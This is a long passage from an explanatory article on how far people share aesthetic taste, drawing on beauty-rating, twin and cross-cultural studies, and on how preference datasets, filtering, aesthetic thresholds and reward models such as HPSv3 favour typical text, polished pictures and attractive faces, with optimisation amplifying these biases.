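Brielmann and Pelli asked 59 more people to rate the beauty of a set of photographs twice, and concluded that shared taste accounted for 19% of the variance in ratings, private taste for 58% and noise for 23%. But they squared the correlations to get these shares. In Hönekopp's scheme, the correlation between two people already equals V_shared divided by the total variance (leaving generosity aside), so it needs no squaring. Without squaring, the shares are roughly 40% shared, 48% private and 12% noise. Private taste is then a little over half of stable taste rather than three-quarters. Even that may be too high, since people gave both ratings in one sitting and could have remembered their first answers.

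### Pictures with the same average

Some pictures divide people much more than others with the same average rating. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) asked people to send in pictures whose beauty was either disputed or undisputed. From about 360 submissions, they chose two sets of four with average beauty ratings of about 3.5 to 4 out of 7. The disputed pictures showed a bull terrier, tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef, and the undisputed ones showed a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house.

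Ratings of the undisputed pictures clustered around the middle of the scale, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.6. Ratings of the disputed pictures tended to bunch at both ends, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.2. For three of the four disputed pictures, a curve with two peaks fitted the ratings better than a curve with one. For the fourth, a coral reef, both curves fitted equally well. Pombo and colleagues had picked the pictures as extreme cases based on only 25 ratings each, so chance probably exaggerated the contrast. The contrast was smaller but still present in a new group of about 50 people.

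A single score can't describe a picture like the bull terrier. Suppose half of viewers rate it 6 and half rate it 1, while everyone rates the farm 3.5. Against a picture that everyone rates 5, the dog wins half the time and the farm never wins. Against one that everyone rates 2, the dog still wins half the time, but the farm always wins. The dog's score would have to be higher than the farm's to explain the first result and lower to explain the second.

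People are poor at noticing this kind of spread. Members of the researchers' own laboratory overlooked the difference between the two sets. Participants could estimate the average of their own ratings for each set of four, but not how much those ratings varied.

### Twins

Genes and upbringing do not seem to fully determine people's tastes, since even identical twins agree only partly. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces by 1,547 Australian twins. They first excluded people whose repeated ratings of the same pictures correlated below 0.5. Across the three kinds of picture, the average correlation was 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people of the same sex and similar age.

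Identical twins share almost all of their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. The gap between 0.60 and 0.64 therefore suggests that genes have a small effect on which pictures people prefer. This assumes that identical twins' experiences are no more alike than fraternal twins' experiences.

Genes had a larger effect on how typical a person's taste was. Bignardi and colleagues measured typicality by correlating each person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone except that person and their twin. Genetic differences accounted for 36% of the variation in typicality for scenes and 33% for faces. For abstract images, the best model included no genetic effect, and twins' shared environment accounted for 29%. These figures do not measure the heritability of a taste for any particular kind of picture, because two people can be equally atypical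 and still like opposite things.

Differences between individuals, including how generously they rated, made up 69% of the total variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These twins agreed more about scenes than faces, whereas Vessel's team had found more agreement about faces than landscapes, so the order may depend on which faces and scenes researchers choose. Abstract images produced the least agreement, much as artworks did in Vessel's experiment.

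### Differences in emphasis and differences in direction

People's preferences can differ in strength or in direction. Two viewers may both prefer paintings of recognisable subjects, one strongly and the other slightly, while a third prefers abstract paintings. A pooled score that favours recognisable subjects ranks the two kinds of painting as the first two viewers would, but reverses the third viewer's ranking.

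Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, looked for both kinds of difference in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Some models let each person give more or less weight to generally valued qualities, while others also let a person reverse a preference. Higashi then gave each model a few judgments from people it had not learned from and tested how well it predicted their other ratings.

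For faces, differences in emphasis were generally enough to account for how people's ratings differed. In one dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and nobody's overall preferences ran opposite to the average. For artworks, models that allowed reversed preferences predicted people's ratings better. The main disagreement was over abstract versus figurative art, and 28% of the 553 raters were on the opposite side from the population, close to the 30% minority in the divided crowd.

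Preferences along the line had a single peak, so these raters did not form a separate group. The average lay only 0.62 standard deviations from indifference, and a bell curve with that average would put about 27% of people on the other side of indifference. The two apparent groups in preference for complexity may likewise have been two halves of one continuous range.

The size of the minority also differed between samples. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, only 3.1% had overall preferences that ran against their group's average, compared with 9.6% in the original sample. Higashi could not tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the different rating scale was responsible. Among the students, reversed preferences in art did not predict reversed preferences in fashion or landscapes, so a developer can't assume that contrarians in one domain will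 be contrarians in another.

### Masks and chords

Fieldwork can show whether people who grew up with different art share a preference. In *BaKwele and American Esthetic Evaluation Compared* (1965), the psychologist Irvin Child and the anthropologist Leon Siroto compared how BaKwele judges and Americans with experience of art evaluated the same photographs of masks made by the BaKwele, a people of Central Africa. The two groups agreed more than they would have by chance.

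The Americans knew little about how the BaKwele used the masks, so the agreement probably came from something visible in the photographs. But both groups knew a lot about art of some kind, so the result may not apply to people with little interest in it. Agreement above chance also leaves room for much disagreement.

Music provides a clearer case of a preference that people don't share. Western listeners generally prefer consonant chords, which sound smooth and settled to them, over dissonant ones. In *Indifference to Dissonance in Native Amazonians Reveals Cultural Variation in Music Perception* (2016), Josh McDermott and co-authors tested the Tsimane', a small-scale society in the Bolivian Amazon with limited exposure to Western music. The Tsimane' rated the two kinds of chord as equally pleasant.

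According to the review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, the Tsimane', like Western listeners, disliked interference, the rough beating that occurs when two frequencies are very close together. This suggests that their ratings weren't just the result of a poorly translated question about pleasantness, or of haphazard answers from people who rarely fill in rating scales. The Tsimane' could also hear harmonicity, which is how well a set of frequencies fits the pattern of a single note, but unlike Western listeners, they didn't prefer it.

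The follow-up study *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations of musical intervals* tested whether Tsimane' listeners hear certain pairs of notes fuse into one sound, and how much they like those pairs. Its title suggests a common way of hearing, but people can evidently hear the same structure in a chord and still differ over whether it is pleasant.

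Others have questioned how far McDermott's conclusion extends. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* accepts that the preference for consonance varies with exposure to Western culture, but argues that the perception of consonance could still have a biological basis. A 2023 experiment, *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals*, also separates conscious judgments from automatic reactions. Annotators report only their conscious judgments, so a shared automatic aversion would not make their answers agree.

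Comparisons between less isolated groups are harder to interpret. *Musical consonance (2025)*, a review of the evidence, points out that music streaming has blurred the differences between countries, especially among the students who often take part in experiments. If students in two countries agree, the reason may be shared biology or exposure to the same music. The review also describes an experiment in Nepal that tested groups of only six and ten people and found mixed results.

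Kramer and colleagues describe work by Leslie Zebrowitz and co-authors in which Tsimane' and American participants rated each other's faces and agreed relatively well about which were attractive. Two societies can therefore share standards for facial attractiveness without sharing them for chords.

### Shapes, colours and melodies in ten countries

Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. Participants rated rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, or pairs of notes played together (harmony) or one after the other (melody). A computer generated each item at random from a continuous range, so the researchers did not have to choose examples familiar to Western participants.

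They then correlated average preferences between the countries, once for particular objects, such as a blue next to a green, and once for the relation between the parts, such as how far apart two colours or notes are.

| Kind of object | Agreement on particular objects | Agreement on relations between parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Colour pairs | 0.84 | 0.46 |
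| Harmony | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Melody | 0.25 | 0.38 |

People in most countries liked bluish colours, whatever colour they were paired with. In harmony, they agreed more about the distance between notes than about how high or low the notes were. Among rectangles, people preferred squares, and South Koreans also liked sides of about 4:3 and 3:2, common proportions for screens and picture frames. People in none of the ten countries showed a special preference for the golden ratio, about 1.618 to 1, which some earlier researchers had thought especially pleasing.

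The preference for squares and symmetrical curves fits earlier evidence that liking for symmetry is widespread. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on symmetrical faces with people in Britain and the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis to support the view that people respond more favourably to curved shapes than to angular ones. In their own results, though, Japanese participants particularly liked straight lines, while French participants liked them least.

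Two countries' average judgments can correlate weakly even if their tastes are the same, because the averages may be unreliable. If each country's average has a reliability of 0.4, identical tastes would produce a correlation of only about 0.4. Lee and colleagues found that the kinds of object with low agreement between countries generally had low reliability within countries too. The figures for melody may therefore reflect noisy judgments or differences between individuals as well as culture.

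A high correlation between countries can also be misleading because it compares averages. Earlier studies found that individuals differ widely in which rectangles they prefer, and people in ten countries could disagree in the same way while the ten averages remained similar. A national average can likewise show a liking for symmetry even though trained artists prefer asymmetry, because there are too few artists to change the average much.

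The study's size also came with limits. Participants had internet access and belonged to a commercial survey panel, so many had probably seen and heard the same global media. They spent about four seconds on each item. The researchers describe the question both as how much people liked an item and as how pleasant it was, and the translations may have balanced the two differently across languages.

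Other recent comparisons use more complex objects. *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness* (Sano and Kawabata, 2025) found that Japanese and American ratings of faces correlated positively, but the groups differed over facial contours. In *Adolescents' cross-cultural aesthetic preferences are shaped by cultural background* (Wang and He, 2026), 400 Chinese and Western adolescents judged art from both traditions. Their preferences were linked to experience and personality as well as to cultural background.

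Larger international surveys don't always show how far taste is shared. In *The Prevalence and Predictors of Experiences of Beauty in 22 Countries*, Lomas, Padgett and colleagues (2026) studied how common experiences of beauty are, but people in two countries could experience beauty equally often and find it in completely different things.

Even a real difference between countries may be a poor guide to individual taste. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer bright colours. With large samples, researchers would easily detect the difference. But a developer who gave everyone in the first country bright pictures and everyone in the second muted ones would be wrong about 40% of people in each country.

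### Culture and training together

Most of this research varies either the viewers or the art, but not both. If Chinese viewers like Chinese paintings more than Western ones, the Chinese paintings in the experiment may have been better. In *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation*, Darda and Cross (2022) therefore showed Indian and Western art to experts and non-experts from both cultures.

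Their first experiment had 92 participants and 35 paintings. Experts were art professionals or had a master's degree in an arts subject. The second had 90 participants, and its experts were dance professionals or had trained for more than eight years. A dancer trained in both ballet and Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical form, performed 38 short sequences in the two styles. Using the same dancer kept her appearance constant, though she may not have been equally good at both.

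Non-experts, but not experts, preferred dance from their own culture. Viewers showed no clear preference for paintings from their own culture, possibly because they often couldn't tell where a painting came from. They identified 70% of the Western paintings but only 55% of the Indian ones, when guessing would give 50%.

The effect of training also depended on culture. Western non-experts rated representational paintings, which show recognisable things, well above abstract ones, but Western experts did not. Indian experts and non-experts both preferred representational paintings, and the difference in how strongly they preferred them was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was too small to test this pattern firmly, and Darda and Cross call it exploratory.

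If the pattern holds, people may learn a taste for abstract art from Western art education rather than develop it through expertise in general. A developer who recruits experts only in Europe could then mistake preferences learned from that education for those of experts everywhere. Treating all Indian experts as a single group would repeat the mistake on a smaller scale, since India has many artistic traditions.

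### Where a single score fits best and worst

The Vienna data can be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost by pooling ratings of different kinds of object. If two sets of ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at r, they put a random pair of objects in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Two women's ratings correlated at about 0.2 for abstract art and 0.5 for faces. One woman's ratings, taken a week apart, correlated at about 0.71 and 0.80 respectively. The square root of the correlation between two women gives the correlation between one woman's ratings and a perfect average of everyone's taste. The square root of the correlation between her own two sets of ratings gives the correlation between one set and a perfect measure of her own taste.

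| How often a woman's ratings of two objects fall in the same order as | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Another woman's ratings | 56% | 67% |
| A perfect average of everyone's taste | 65% | 75% |
| A perfect measure of her own taste | 82% | 85% |

A pooled score therefore loses about 10 percentage points for faces and 17 for abstract art, even with unlimited annotators. Faces, natural scenes and simple shapes are the best candidates for pooling, while art, architecture, voices and possibly melody are poor ones.

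Whether pooling is suitable depends on how much people disagree and on whether the same people lose out each time. Higashi also analysed ratings of jokes by about 11,000 people, who agreed even less than the people who rated artworks. Yet allowing for people whose preferences reverse the average improved the predictions for jokes only slightly. A single score for jokes will often be wrong, but there is little sign that it consistently favours what one group dislikes, although this comparison of models can miss some reversals. With abstract and figurative art, more than a quarter of one large sample preferred the opposite of what the average favoured. Pooling is least suitable for objects like these, because the same people lose out each time.

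## Audits of preference data and reward models

Researchers have also found higher scores for typical text, polished pictures and attractive faces in the preference data and reward models that developers use. An unusual output can score badly because annotators dislike it, or because developers discarded the comparisons it won. These causes need different remedies, but developers can't tell from a low score alone which one is responsible. Training against the score can then turn a small disadvantage into a large one.

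### Typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a preference for typical text, one of the biases that all annotators might share. They measured typicality with base models, which are language models that have learned to predict text but have had no training on human preferences. A base model gives high probability to wording that resembles much of what it learned from. In their account, the reward that annotators' choices imply is

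r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, r_true is how well the response does its job, and π_ref is its probability under the base model. The last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical response had the higher helpfulness rating. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these pairs gave an α of 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair would be rated more helpful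 about 59% of the time. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets without controlling for correctness. The chosen response was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. The rates were lowest, at 52% to 56%, for summaries that people compared. They were 58% to 60% for UltraFeedback, where the language model GPT-4 judged the responses, so a tendency to favour probable text isn't always evidence about human psychology.

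RLHF can strengthen this bias. The optimal model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), so the typicality term multiplies them by a further π_ref(y)^(α/β). The noise is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out, which leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model produces one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the odds become 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69/31. If γ is 10, the first joke appears 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that typicality bias can cause mode collapse even if the reward model and the training algorithm work perfectly. In mode collapse, a trained model gives a few typical outputs where many good ones exist. This explanation is compatible with those that attribute mode collapse to the algorithm, since the same α causes more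 collapse as β falls.

The team fitted α = 0.57 to the average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses that are all T tokens long, γ is therefore 1 + α/(βT). At β = 0.1, this is about 1.29 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. Putting α straight into the formula, without adjusting for length, would wrongly give 6.7. With the adjustment, the 60/40 split would become about 63/37 for the jokes and would barely change for the longer answers.

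Typicality can still matter for long answers that differ more. A response one standard deviation more typical per token has about 1.42 times the odds of winning a comparison. At β = 0.1, RLHF raises that figure to the tenth power, which multiplies the response's odds of appearing by about 33.

The estimates also don't establish that annotators were expressing a taste. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, and an answer with awkward grammar or a muddled order is often both improbable and hard to use. Annotators who mark it down may be doing what almost any reader would want. Developers need to separate taste from clarity, because answers would become harder to use if training stopped rewarding clear ones. Fluency theory doesn't help with this, since it treats clear text as pleasant partly because it is easy to process. A better test would match the pairs for clarity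 too, or use poems, where an improbable line may be the best one.

### Responses that divide annotators

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on requests that have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 25 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 for each of 750 responses, and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. They then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and the ratings of four language models acting as judges.

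The scores followed the averages less closely among responses that were similar in quality or that divided the annotators. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn mostly from clear-cut comparisons. The models may therefore give quite different scores to responses that people like about equally, and RLHF would then favour one for no good reason.

Some of the drop would occur even if the reward models were as accurate on these responses as on any others. If a reward model's scores correlate at 0.6 with the average ratings of all the responses, and its errors are equally large everywhere, the correlation falls to 0.35 among responses whose averages vary half as much. Selecting the most divisive responses has a similar effect. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 always average 3, so the most divisive responses have similar averages, and chance accounts for more of the differences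 between them. The smallest of these subsets also contained only about 15 responses.

Comparing a reward model's scores with average ratings can't show whether the model neglects a minority, because averages hide divided opinions like those about the bull terrier. A more direct test could use the 25 separate ratings to check, for example, whether the same annotators keep disagreeing with the score.

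Jiang and colleagues also found that language models give similar answers to such requests, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. In their plot of metaphors about time from 25 models, most answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them, a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons. They also showed that answers to the same prompt score as similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt does not explain all of their similarity.

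Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine the results on reward models. Neither team compared the models' answers with people's, and Jiang and colleagues did not determine why the models' answers were similar. This similarity is therefore weak evidence about annotators' tastes.

### Pictures that break the usual rules

Some users want a picture that most people would call bad, such as a blurred photograph or a scene in clashing colours. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether reward models give such pictures credit when the prompt asks for them. They had a language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite 300 captions of everyday scenes so that each requested two to four unconventional qualities. They took these qualities from the guidelines of an earlier rating project, which described them as bad.

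Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The researchers used Qwen3-VL to pick the picture that better fitted the unconventional request. They gave each reward model the same request and recorded how often it scored that picture higher.

| Model | Agreement with Qwen3-VL's choice |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 97% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91% |
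| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP measure how well a picture matches a text. Their high agreement suggests that a fairly simple model could match the requests with pictures. Several reward models also did well, so training on preferences doesn't always cause the problem. But Human Preference Score (HPS) did worse with each later version in the table. In its developers' tests, HPSv3 predicts which picture annotators will choose more accurately than the two earlier versions do, but here it did worse than chance.

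In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, edited them to look sad, fearful or angry, and paired them with prompts that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching face higher 44% of the time for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. BLIP did so 95%, 79% and 96% of the time.

Real photographs produced a similar result. The team selected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or other unconventional qualities from a photography contest site, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. Even when the prompt asked for the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average.

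The researchers also scored about 10,000 paintings with HPSv3, using captions written by a language model. The paintings averaged 5.86, while images from the leading generators average more than 10. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

These averages are harder to interpret than the two-picture tests. HPSv3 learned only from comparisons between pictures for the same prompt, so its training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. Paintings may also be unlike the training pictures, which came mostly from generators and photographers. A low score could then reflect unfamiliar material rather than a dislike learned from annotators.

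The 300-prompt test has two limitations. Qwen3-VL wrote the requests and set the reference answers, so its quirks could affect both, although human judges agreed closely with its choices (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The requests also came from descriptions of bad quality, so some were for technical faults rather than an established style. If preference datasets contain few such requests, reward models have had little chance to learn that a blurred picture can be the correct response to a request.

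A request also doesn't always reflect the user's own taste, since someone may want an ugly picture for a poster about pollution but hang something different at home. The human judges assessed how well pictures fitted the requests, so the test doesn't include liking ratings from people who enjoy such pictures. The test shows that some reward models penalise what a user explicitly asked for, which would hurt users, including those with unusual tastes.

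### How HPSv3 learned its scores

To collect the comparisons for *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) showed annotators two pictures for the same prompt and asked them to choose one. They told annotators to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, not only how well the picture matched the text. An annotator who followed these instructions could reasonably choose a beautiful picture over a closer match. Some of HPSv3's failures on unconventional requests may therefore come from the instructions.

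About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40 years old. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because such a group knows current trends and can represent "fashion-conscious consumers". The data therefore reflect few older people's tastes, though reweighting could help.

Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, with a convergence rate of 80%. Before starting work, annotators had to give the accepted answer for at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. Like the screening test for *ImageReward*, this test can exclude careful people with unusual tastes.

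It might even exclude many artists. If the 80% means that a typical artist agreed with the majority on 80% of pairs, that artist would have a 63% chance of passing a test of 20 random pairs. An artist who agreed with the majority on 70% of pairs would have a 24% chance.

The next step filtered for agreement among the annotators who had passed. Between 9 and 19 of them judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. Confidence can be higher than the share of votes. In one of their examples, a split of eight to one had a confidence of 98%. Even so, the filter favours pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

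Filtering for agreement can remove almost all trace of a minority's preference. In the divided crowd, 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B. If a pair enters the data only when at least eight of nine annotators agree, a random panel would choose A by that margin 19.6% of the time and B only 0.04% of the time. The filter would discard about 80% of the panels, and A would win 99.8% of the remaining comparisons.

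The gap between the scores would then be 6.1 instead of 0.85. RLHF on the filtered data with β = 1 would favour A as strongly as RLHF on all the votes with a β of about 0.14. Filtering would remove almost all of the 30%'s influence before anyone trained a reward model, and a weak KL penalty would make the result even more lopsided.

Only 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs used to train HPSv3 had passed through this filter. A model trained on hand-picked examples selected another 250,000 from an older dataset. The remaining 620,000 came from other collections, including choices by users of the image service Midjourney, so they may still include dissenting preferences.

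The filter makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise. Ma and colleagues generally treat it as noise, although they acknowledge that preference is subjective. HPSv3 estimates an average score and a spread for each picture, and they present the spread as a way to handle uncertain or mistaken labels. They also report that annotators agreed more on the new dataset than on its predecessor (76.5% against 59.9%), and they regard this as a sign of quality. But annotators also agree more when pairs are easier to judge, and comparing good photographs with the output of weak generators could make them easier.

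A dataset can therefore include an expert check and still discard dissent. The artists helped decide who could vote, but the filtered data does not include their own disagreements or those of most divided panels.

### A threshold for beauty

Developers also use aesthetic scores to choose a generator's training pictures. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, made an influential model for this purpose, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It estimates how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10, without using a prompt. It learned from average ratings rather than pairwise choices, but it still gives each picture one score for everyone.

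LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion web pictures with scores of at least 4.5, and the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on this collection. Only about 625,000, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, a threshold researchers often use for high quality. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) investigates which pictures meet this threshold.

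They first scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached the threshold of 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, or from the Islamic department. The type of object may explain much of this difference, because only one of 37,709 pictures of European sculpture and decorative arts reached the threshold either. Comparing works in the same medium from different cultures would be a fairer test of cultural bias.

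The medium is less likely to explain the results from WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western art. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or higher. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. If a developer applied this threshold to WikiArt, a generator would have no abstract paintings to learn from, even though Higashi found that people disagree about such art.

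A high threshold can exclude nearly all pictures in a style whose average score is only modestly lower than another's. If scores for two styles follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5 and averages of 5.5 and 5.0, about 2.3% of pictures in the first style would reach a threshold of 6.5, but only 0.13% in the second. The first style would pass about 17 times as often.

The ratings used to train the predictor came from a narrow group of people. About 60% of the training pictures were photographs from an English-language contest site, with a median of 201 ratings per photograph. Another 34% were generated pictures. At least half of these had only one rating, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for this set. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining pictures. LAION's founder, who built the predictor alone, gave the three sets equal weight because he liked the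 results.

Averaging also removed information about unconventional work. The researchers who collected the contest photographs kept every photograph's full distribution of votes, and found that those that divided voters were often unconventional, for example in their use of technique. Taylor and colleagues point out that the predictor loses this information because it learned only from the averages. The choice of raters and the averaging can therefore both lower the scores of unusual pictures, and the threshold can then exclude them.

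Ma and colleagues report a different bias in the same predictor, which strongly favoured oil paintings. They trained a replacement on 20,000 newly rated pictures before selecting photographs for HPSv3. New ratings can correct a bias that the developers notice, but the replacement still gives one score per picture.

### Attractive faces and the wording of the question

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested annotators' judgments directly. They told 47 people that every face was AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Participants ranked sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", and later rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was.

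The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, on the assumption that they were of similar technical quality. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher under both instructions. The tendency was weaker when the instructions asked about fidelity (p = 0.028). The faces they found more familiar didn't rank reliably higher, so mere exposure is an unlikely explanation. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

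Whether favoring attractive faces is a bias depends on the question. People who say they prefer an attractive face are accurately reporting their preference, but if they also rank it higher for technical quality, they have let attractiveness affect a judgment about something else. Developers who combine the two questions can't tell which happened.

The preference can also affect public rankings of image generators. The team simulated a contest between less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones, using the participants' rankings to decide each match. The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of matches. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller.

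Mannering and colleagues looked for the same preference in reward models by editing 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. For PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, no attribute correlated more strongly with the score than attractiveness, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30, and it disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each face. HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two sets of real photographs, so flaws in the edited pictures can't fully explain the result.

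The instructions for ImageReward's annotators put more weight on fidelity and less on personal preference than those for the other datasets. This fits the experiment with people and suggests that better wording could reduce the bias. But the reward models also differ in their pictures, annotators and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. Researchers could isolate it by randomly assigning instructions to annotators and training a reward model on each set of answers.

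Most annotators seem to share the preference for attractive faces, so reweighting annotators won't remove it. Developers can instead change the question they ask annotators or correct the score afterwards. Mannering and colleagues corrected the score by subtracting an amount that depended on each face's predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 and one generator, this reduced the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

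### What optimisation adds

Optimising a picture for a reward model's score can turn a tendency in the model into an obvious change in the picture. Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face". They then used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which a picture starts, to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. Over 20 steps, the faces' average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator could follow the prompt beforehand, so the change came from optimising for the score.

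Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in DanceFlux, a version of the image generator Flux Dev trained further to raise its HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. About 64% of the time, its picture for an unconventional request fitted that request no better than its picture for the ordinary caption. On a measure of how well faces showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored lower than Flux Dev for anger (0.27 against 0.51) but higher for happiness (0.61 against 0.50).

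This loss isn't inevitable. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to raise its PickScore produced more polished pictures than the original, but its success rate on unconventional requests wasn't reliably lower. Google's Nano Banana followed both ordinary and unconventional requests well.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to study how optimising pictures for a reward model changes the people shown. They optimised pictures of people from particular groups, using prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. After optimisation for HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people as showing White people. In a separate test with prompts that specified race and gender, optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

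Annotators can't be the only source of these changes, because CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions rather than preference votes, produced some of them too. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures for their CLIP scores, the classifier relabelled about 26% of the women as men. Many reward models start from CLIP or a similar model, so they may inherit associations that better recruitment of annotators would not remove.

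The link with attractiveness seems to have a different origin. Attractiveness was the facial attribute most closely related to the scores of four of the five reward models trained on preferences, but it was not among the top five for CLIP. This result and the participants' rankings suggest that the annotators' judgments are an important source of the link.

The direction of the change also depends on the reward model. Optimising for ImageReward, like optimising for CLIP, often turned women into men, while Mannering and colleagues found that training generators with HPSv2.1 or PickScore made faces younger and more feminine. The two teams used different prompts and methods, which could also explain the contrast. Optimisation can therefore exaggerate whichever traits the reward model scores highly, rather than always changing images in the same way.

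A developer could measure how much each stage contributes by training one reward model on every vote and another only on near-unanimous pairs, then optimising the same generator against each. A third run could use a score that involves no human judgments, such as the fine-detail score that Abdel Magid and colleagues included as a control. Any change that appeared in all three runs would be unlikely to come from the annotators or the filter.

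## Expert and general readers judging AI writing

When AI models imitated well-known authors from written instructions, trained writers usually preferred imitations written by people, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. Pooling their votes would have put the AI text ahead. But both groups preferred the AI's imitations of an author after researchers trained a model on that author's books. So whether experts and the public disagree can depend on the text they are judging as well as on the readers.

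### One task for writers and machines

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) wanted to know whether AI imitations could compete with authors' own books, which matters in copyright law. They recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, most of which award a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The writers imitated authors from a list of 50 that included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, they received 20 excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of the passage to write, and they could write up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total.

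GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and wrote one excerpt per author. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They left the passages that the models would have to recreate out of the training data.

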